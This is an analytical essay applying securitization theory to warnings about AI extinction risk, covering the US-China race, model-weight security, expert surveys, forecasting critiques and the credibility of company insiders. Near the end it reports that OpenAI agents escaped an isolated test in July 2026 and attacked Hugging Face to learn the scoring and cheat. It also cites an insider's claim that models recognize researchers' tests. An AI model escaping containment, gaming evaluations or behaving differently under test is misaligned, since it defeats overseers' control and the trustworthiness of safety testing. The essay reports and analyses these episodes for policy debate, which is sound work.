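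*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, finds a contradiction in fearing both an enemy's AI and the loss of control over one's own. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, alliances and everything else that decides wars. The two fears are compatible, since a person can worry both that an enemy will get a weapon and that it will explode in their own hands. Bauschard's objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner, whose plan depends on the winner being able to control its AI.

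### A measure that helps both: protecting model weights

National defence and human survival sometimes require the same action. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) uses nuclear policy to argue that the two are often intertwined, because a state that ignores threats to civilization also fails in its first task, ensuring its own survival. He blames the strategic culture of rival great powers for hiding this connection. Security for AI models is a good test of his argument.

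A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be copied like any other file. A thief with a copy and enough computers could run the model without paying to train it, and could often remove its safeguards with a little more training. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect weights better and partly to improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. The company has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

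For the United States the gain is plain, because a rival has to do its own work. Humanity benefits in several ways:

- Fewer groups can run a powerful model without its safeguards, including criminals and terrorists who have nothing to do with China.
- A slowdown becomes worth more. If a rival can steal the newest model, a company that stops to test it has merely handed over the lead.
- Controls on copying files out of a laboratory also hinder a model that tries to copy itself out, provided the engineers plan for a thief who is already inside.

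Protecting model weights from theft does not need China's consent and takes nothing from China that it had a right to, so it should provoke China less than a trade restriction would. However, a locked-down laboratory is harder for outsiders to inspect. thezvi reports that independent evaluators inside AI companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to guard their intellectual property. Security against theft also does not make a developer's own model safer, so it lowers the shared risk only if the company is careful with the weights it keeps.

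### A measure that sets them against each other: the race

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and wants four months of extra safety work on a new model. It can do the work and still be two months ahead. Then intelligence analysts estimate that the lead is only three months. If national security comes first, the developer must cut the safety work to less than three months to stay ahead. The Chinese company sees its American rival hurrying and cuts its own tests. The danger to everyone has risen, although neither government decided to accept more of it and the estimate may have been wrong.

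Amodei accepts the constraint in this example. In the September essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. On this reasoning, a national advantage gives humanity more time. Anthropic similarly hopes that democracies can gain a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with the Chinese Communist Party.

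The weak point in the case for getting ahead first is that the leading country may never use the time it gains for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay, Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the problem is largely psychological, since people who fear losing a race keep finding new evidence that China is catching up, and that "get ahead first" could block regulation for good. A few conversations on one trip are weak evidence about a whole government, but the lack of a stated number still matters, because a country that meant to use its lead for safety would need to know when that lead was large enough.

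How the United States widens its lead also matters. Export controls on chips do so by slowing the other side, but faster American development, including the use of AI to improve AI, does so by speeding up the process that Amodei wants to slow.

The conflict may also be milder than either side supposes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from American models' outputs, published techniques and sometimes stolen secrets. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article does not count this as slowing down, because the American companies would keep building.

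Cutting computing power sets a developer back less than it seems to, for a different reason. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took. If the multiple were ten, a developer that gave up half its computers would lose only about 0.3 of a step, the base-ten logarithm of 2. These are estimates of how rivals would respond to something no country has tried. If they are roughly right, the United States could do a good deal for humanity without weakening its position much.

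Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead, and the rest of the American industry kept working.

### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

Rival governments came closest to naming a common danger when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up an incident-reporting channel. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same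 substance but refers to artificial intelligence rather than superintelligence.

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always stay under human control, while Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* adds that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Judged by Sears's third condition, the beliefs of leaders, a shared securitization had little chance of success.

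InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel agreed with China and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The agreement's published terms do not require either country to limit what its developers build, slow them down, test models before release or admit inspectors. The deal came in the same package as tariff cuts and coal purchases.

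A hotline also does not need humanity as its referent object. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because each feared that a misunderstanding would destroy its own country. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue, saying it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, which would be more ambitious than a hotline.

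At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had said much the same about the use of nuclear weapons. The principle protects people everywhere, but it also suits any leader who wants to keep command of his army.

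Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives a reason not to expect the dialogue to grow into something larger. He draws on a study of the European Union and Russia, whose trade and energy deals continued for years while their political relationship collapsed. On this view, practical cooperation can continue indefinitely alongside strategic rivalry and rarely softens it. Max does not test the analogy on AI, but events around the Shenzhen meeting fit it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said after the meeting that the limits on chip sales would continue.

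## What gives scientists the authority to declare a threat

Scientists who warn of extinction cannot rely on the authority of public office, as presidents and ministers can. Securitization theorists disagree about what else can give these scientists authority.

### Authority that speakers hold and authority that they claim

Stritzel favours the positional account, in which speakers have authority before they say anything. This authority comes from their rank, reputation, prizes and employers, and it works because the audience already recognizes these.

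The performative account develops Wæver's idea that a security claim can create its speaker's authority. Its defenders draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who used Rosa Parks as an example. Parks had no legal right to keep her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955, but her refusal to move gave her claim to it an authority that the law denied. Declaring a threat may similarly make someone an authority on it.

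If authority is positional, a warning should carry about as much weight as the speaker's existing credentials, and an unknown speaker should fail to persuade. If it is performative, some speakers should gain authority by giving the warning, either on their own subject or on a new one.

Trine Villumsen Berling's 2011 article on science and securitization covers three ways in which science can enter a security claim:

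- Objectivation: researchers turn a disputed matter into something that people treat as a fact, so that it no longer looks like anybody's opinion.
- The authority of the speaker, who may be a scientist.
- The mobilization of scientific facts: someone takes up a finding and uses it in a political argument.

Campaigners can cite scientific findings to mobilize people without a scientist present, and may change a finding when they repeat it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view among surveyed AI researchers was a "10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question was broader, covering human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scher's version is stronger than what the researchers said, because someone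 who expected people to survive but lose power over their future could also have answered 10%.

### How climate scientists gained authority by raising an alarm

Bentley Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, groups Berling with the positional account and proposes something closer to the performative one. He asks how climate change rose up the international agenda between 1979 and 1988. In both years, scientists' main estimate was that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. This counts against the usual explanation that scientists became influential by reducing uncertainty.

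What changed was how they described the danger. At a conference in Toronto in 1988, scientists and policymakers declared that the consequences of humanity's experiment with the atmosphere "could be second only to a nuclear war". They also stressed how much nobody could foresee. Allan's mechanism works in three steps:

1. Scientists describe a future in which change comes faster than societies can adapt, and in ways that nobody can fully predict.
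2. Policymakers who had never thought about that future begin to fear it.
3. They then need people who can tell them what is coming, and the scientists who raised the alarm are the obvious candidates.

Scientists can strengthen their own authority by heightening uncertainty. In May 2023, AI researchers compared extinction risk with nuclear war, a comparison also used in climate warnings, but they had no equivalent of the 3°C warming estimate that supported those warnings.

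### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton had considerable positional authority before he warned anyone about AI. He had worked on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, since the 1970s, had been at Google since 2013, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

Geoffrey Hinton probably gained authority by leaving Google, because listeners no longer had to wonder whether he was protecting his employer. If authority came only from a person's position, he should have lost some. The sacrifice was modest, though, since he was 75 and said it was time to retire anyway.

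Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize came too late to explain the attention he received in 2023, but it made him known to people who had never heard of the Turing Award. Common Dreams, for instance, identifies him as a Nobel Prize winner. The Nobel committee honoured discoveries about neural networks and did not assess his forecasts.

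The best known of those forecasts is Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He said in 2024 that his own estimate would be above 50%, but that he gives a lower one because people whose opinions he takes seriously think the danger is smaller. The figure others quote as his expert judgment therefore partly reflects his colleagues' views.

In September 2026 Hinton briefed members of Congress. According to Common Dreams, he has warned that they have "maybe a year" left to act. This deadline is the point of no return that the grammar of security requires, but setting it depends on politics as well as computer science. Someone who knows how fast AI is improving may still misjudge how long a legislature needs to act.

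Senator Sanders cited Hinton's estimate and asked, if leading scientists fear a loss of control, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" This is mobilization in Berling's sense, because Sanders used a scientist's concern to support three separate policies with different drawbacks: a moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Both accounts explain part of Hinton's case. His credentials got him a hearing, and by resigning and repeating the warning he also became an authority on whether humanity will survive, a subject on which he had no standing before 2023. Yann LeCun shared the same Turing Award but thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero, so the award alone cannot settle whom to believe.

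### Yoshua Bengio and the scientists who sign together

Governments have also given authority to Bengio, the third winner of that award. He signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in the spring of 2023, and in November the British government announced that he would lead an international scientific review of AI safety. The latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Officials were unlikely to choose an unknown researcher, but they chose him after he had begun to warn. The post gave him a reason to address governments that an award does not.

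As chair of a review, Bengio has to report disagreement among experts, which he can leave out when he signs an open letter. Because he does both, an audience may mistake his own view for the review's finding.

Scientists can also pool their authority. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and 23 others, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, published an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. In September 2026 academics and AI company scientists signed a paper together. Company scientists have access to models that the public cannot use, but listeners may suspect them of serving their employers. Most academics are more independent but have less access to these models. The two groups can vouch for each other by signing together, although their agreement adds little evidence if they have all read the same results.

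Established researchers can lend authority to less known ones in the same way. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his extinction warning, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control might not end in extinction.

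### The argument from expertise

Theories of authority explain why people listen to scientists. Whether people should believe them is a different matter, and it depends on an argument that usually goes unstated:

1. Machine-learning researchers understand AI systems.
2. They broadly agree that AI could cause human extinction.
3. Forecasting extinction falls within what they understand.
4. So people should believe them.

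### What machine-learning researchers understand

Researchers know how to build and train AI systems, but they understand much less about why a trained model behaves as it does. Engineers choose the architecture and the data, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Many of the warnings are based on this gap in understanding. As in Allan's climate case, admitting ignorance can make a warning more persuasive, because listeners are alarmed when builders do not understand what they have built.

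The arguments about extinction also come from a specialized literature that most machine-learning researchers have not studied. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well they know it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Some respondents were doctoral students, and a year of professional experience was enough to qualify.

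Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It is a central step in many arguments that AI could become uncontrollable. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

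That 77% is weaker support for the warnings than it looks, because 43% also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The two figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. A researcher can think, without contradiction, that the profession should take a danger seriously and that campaigners exaggerate it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. Reading a passage, in most cases about the dangers of AI or other new technologies, barely changed respondents' opinions. 51% thought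 self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, so some accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term.

LeCun knows the argument for extinction risk and rejects it. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence, so engineers need not build it into machines. Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that even without this wish, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards.

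Their disagreement is largely about whether developers can reliably put safeguards into a system. LeCun treats this as normal engineering, comparable to making any other machine safe. Russell and Bengio doubt this, and modern training methods give them some support, because developers reward the behaviour they want rather than writing goals into the model directly. LeCun told TVW that he worried most about "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive.

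### How far researchers agree

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

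On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, answered by 1,489 people, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers therefore widely agree that the danger is more than negligible, but they disagree about its size, since nearly half gave a figure below 10%.

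Figures cited as expert opinion often refer to different events. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's later survey, which asked experts what would happen if AI improved rapidly up to 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used yet another definition.

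| Who answered | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median about 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts assuming rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 10% |
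| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated those in which they claimed expertise. For each one, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. It fell to 12% if companies and governments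 took practical and affordable precautions.

In the study by Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" meant far less than extinction. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have met the study's financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters who used a threshold of 800 million deaths put the probability by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%. The study is good evidence that specialists expect serious harm from AI, but poor evidence about extinction.

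The choice of respondents could also bias the estimates in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The AI Impacts team thinks it probably reached too few researchers at frontier developers, who now publish less. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, which may have attracted worried people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Audience members at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5% before the event began.

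Some of the disagreement may not depend on technical facts. Field found that beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people control or as an agent that may escape their control. Allan describes a similar disagreement from 1983, when the economist Thomas Schelling and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency worked from much the same climate science. Schelling trusted people to adapt and saw no need for urgent action, while the officials feared changes that nobody could anticipate.

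*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a stronger sign that AI researchers would accept exceptional action than a probability estimate, because it is a preference about policy. However, the result combines people who want a slightly slower schedule with people who want a halt.

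### What a median probability measures

Aviation regulators can count accidents per million flights, and anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% predictions by counting how often it rained on those days. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has never happened and can happen only once, with nobody left to record it.

The median of 10% summarizes what the surveyed researchers believe and does not measure how often AI destroys a civilization. Surveying ten times as many researchers would give a more precise estimate of what they think, but it would not correct a mistake that most of them shared. Saeri and colleagues likewise say their own figures summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

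The median rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean on the same question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can double when a modest number of respondents near the middle change their minds. Readers can easily misinterpret such a jump as a doubling of the danger.

Survey answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2042. When asked about machines that could fully automate every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

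AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the team's extinction figures by explaining that the team randomly assigned respondents different versions of the question, and that in 2023 all three versions produced a median of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the answers did not result from one particular phrasing, but it does not show that they are accurate.

### Whether extinction is something they can forecast

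To forecast extinction, even a researcher who understood AI systems perfectly would also need to know how a hostile system could obtain weapons, how quickly governments would react, and whether rival states would cooperate to shut it down. Training in machine learning doesn't cover these questions, and nobody else has mastered all of them either. That is why Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, direct their objection at every kind of forecaster.

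*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* examines how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physical theory and the record of earlier impacts, but AI forecasters have no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, and a good record on short-term questions does not show that a forecaster can distinguish a 1% chance of a unique event from a 0.01% chance.

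Their conclusion is political as well as statistical. They argue that in a liberal democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that do not depend on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would disadvantage people who benefit from open models in order to guard against a speculative risk. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible.

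One reply is that governments often have to decide without reliable numbers. They maintain armies, for example, even though they have no frequency for the outbreak of a particular war. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, accepts that some of the most important questions will stay highly uncertain and that people must work out how to proceed anyway. This reply works well against anyone who treats the lack of a reliable probability as proof of safety. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to using doubtful numbers to justify costly restrictions, because the benefit of a restriction is also unknown when the probability is unknown.

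Other critics deny that forecasters have only intuition to go on. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* complains that participants in forecasting exercises largely ignored existing models of AI risk, including one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In 2021 Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier steps had happened:

- It becomes possible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically: 65%.
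- People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones: 40%.
- Some of the systems seek power in harmful ways: 65%.
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The six figures multiply to about 5%. The model improves on a bare estimate because a critic can see which step to dispute. But each input is still a judgment. Someone who halves both 40% figures gets 1.3%, and no data can show who is right. Carlsmith's model therefore answers the complaint that forecasters give no reasons, but not the complaint that reasonable people can reject their numbers.

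A third reply is that evidence can accumulate before any catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptics and worried experts together to learn what would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. One of the most important questions for both groups was whether independent evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI had abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown.

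Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, of the OpenAI agents that escaped an isolated test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They pursued a goal by means that nobody had authorized, roughly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But they were not trying to survive or to gain power for its own sake, and better isolation might have stopped them, so LeCun can still call the episode an engineering failure. Machine-learning researchers are well qualified to investigate which explanation fits the agents' behaviour, much more so than to estimate the probability of human extinction.

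## What gives company leaders and their staff authority

People who work at frontier developers have an advantage over most academics when they warn about AI, because they see models before the public does. Jacob Coxon relied on this in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) when he said that models now recognize researchers' tests, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A few insiders, including chief executives, have a second advantage because they can decide whether to train the next model. But audiences have reason to distrust all of these speakers, because they earn their living by building what they warn about.

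### A speaker who makes the danger

Securitizing actors usually warn about someone else's weapons and ask for powers to use against others. The chief executive of a frontier developer warns about his own company's products, calls for measures that would restrict the company, and presents it as part of the protection, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic does. In his November essay, Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk from the whole industry, because its good practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy them. He calls this a "race to the top", and by his account the world would be in more danger without Anthropic.

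Amodei declares the threat himself, so under the 1998 definition he is a securitizing actor and not a functional actor. This is odd, since much of his influence comes from the models his company builds. The two terms make more sense when applied to what people do on a given occasion. Amodei acts as a securitizing actor when he publishes a warning and asks for legal limits, and Anthropic acts as a functional actor when it trains a model, competes for customers or lobbies Congress.

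The two roles can conflict. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter post hostile to Anthropic, Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that the company had been promoting a draft bill on Capitol Hill. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state law. Six weeks after the Politico report, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed.

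Tech Trenches treats the leaked bill as the better guide to what the company wants. That is reasonable, since lobbyists expected only congressional staff to read it. But the company moved closer to its critics' position after the leak, so the essay may reflect a real change of view.

A chief executive's warning depends more on his own conduct for its credibility than a minister's does. Amodei runs one of the frontier developers he tells to slow down, so people can check whether he follows his own advice.

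### The self-interest argument

Critics of the company warnings have usually made their case in parts. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A warning that a technology could end humanity advertises how powerful it is.
2. The warning invites rules that established companies can afford, and it presents them as the only people able to control the technology.
3. It draws attention away from harms that AI products already cause.
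4. So company leaders gain from such warnings whether or not they are true.
5. So nobody should treat the warnings as evidence of danger.

When the May 2023 statement came out, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* that it looked like a media stunt and made the companies' technology seem "way more powerful and effective than it is". Some later warnings read like advertisements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Coxon's prediction of systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly "a positioning statement".

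However, companies rarely sell a product by saying that it might kill the customer. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, shows how unusual the AI companies' approach is by pointing out that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. The comparison is also a reason to doubt that the approach is good for business, because the nuclear industry had a strong incentive to find out what sells.

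The second premise has better support. Government testing, resident outside inspectors and a compulsory wait between models would cost a large company much the same as a small one, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market. Another point of conflict is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was not among the signatories of a summer 2026 letter supporting them. Three days later the company denied having sought a ban on such models, but it warned of misuse and asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Such a crackdown would mainly hurt rivals trying to catch up.

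However, Amodei would apply his proposed law only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would bind Anthropic from the first day and spare most small firms until they became competitors. Companies also oppose some rules. A week before he signed the May 2023 statement, Sam Altman threatened that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its AI Act. The critics can reply that companies want rules of their own design, and the October draft bill fits that explanation fairly well.

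The third premise was the most common in 2023. Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said the statement misdirected public attention away from consent for data use, the legality of AI systems and the false information they produce. The computer scientist Deborah Raji asked why a problem had to threaten extinction to matter. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a new way to escape regulation by talking about hypothetical future harm.

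Kayser-Bril supports this with two episodes. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, but none of them stopped work. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction sentence and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken the AI Act. The first episode shows that the executives did not act on their words, though each could say he was waiting for the others. The second shows only that one event followed another, and the Commission had other reasons to go easy on industry, including wanting Europe to have its own AI companies. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks executives noticed that the story worked.

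Even if all three premises are true, step 5 does not follow. A surgeon who earns money from operations may still be right that a patient needs one. The patient should get a second opinion, not conclude that she is healthy. The argument does support giving a company leader's warning less weight than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain, and looking for evidence that does not depend on the leader's word.

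Critics sometimes go further and say that the leaders do not believe their own warnings. As evidence against this as a general claim, Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in the field have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, when nobody had a product to promote. Amodei says he worked on AI risks as early as 2016, before he helped found Anthropic. This does not show that every executive who took up the language later believes it.

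In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha defends Amodei by arguing that he made the same case when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and once Anthropic led. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cynical chief executive could have made the same case at every stage. A company in second place gains if rules slow the leader, and a company in first place gains if rules stop others from catching up.

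### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A better way to answer the self-interest argument is to look at what people sacrifice by giving a warning. Economists call an action a costly signal when people who do not mean what they say would have to give up too much to imitate it. The size of the sacrifice matters less than whether it separates sincere people from insincere ones.

Some invented figures illustrate why giving up shares is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an insider believes his own warning. If 10% of sincere insiders would give up valuable shares to warn the public, but only 1% of insincere ones would, then seeing an insider do so raises that chance to 91%. If 90% of sincere executives would publish an alarming essay, and 60% of insincere ones would too, the essay raises it only to 60%. Neither act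 shows whether the warning is true, because sincere people can be mistaken.

In the second half of 2026, staff and leaders at frontier developers gave several warnings that can be judged this way. The speakers asked for very different things.

| Warning | What the speakers asked for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI development later | The US government, with other countries |
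| Jacob Coxon, September | No particular measure | Nobody named |
| Evan Hubinger, September | No particular measure | Nobody named |
| Dario Amodei, 12 September | Inspectors inside companies, common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress, an attempt at global coordination | Companies, then democratic governments, then rival states |
| Alexandr Wang, 22 November | "Meaningfully different actions", not specified | The whole industry |
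| Dario Amodei, 30 November | A law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, resident inspectors and waiting periods, with power to block unsafe models | Governments, with first steps by Anthropic |

Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he had helped make Anthropic's systems more capable. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both of "gambling with our lives". His resignation from Anthropic drew extra attention because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed, the company has made responsible development part of its identity.

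Coxon resigned after four months. Anthropic employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He would have reached six months in early November, shortly before those shares began trading publicly. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Axios contrasts him with people who had resigned earlier over safety, particularly from Google, after working there for years and presumably receiving their shares.

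This is about as strong as a costly signal gets in the AI debate, since someone who wanted both attention and money could have waited eight weeks and had both. However, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has not given up his whole stake in the industry. His post also drew over 115 million views, and he may benefit from the attention. Nobody has published the value of what he lost, and the account is his own, although Anthropic could easily have contradicted it.

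His sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but expected that companies under pressure to race would cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped colleagues justify pressing ahead.

**Evan Hubinger** leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and backed Coxon publicly without resigning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, an estimate that Tom's Hardware had credited to Coxon. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many readers took the post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before the company was due to go public.

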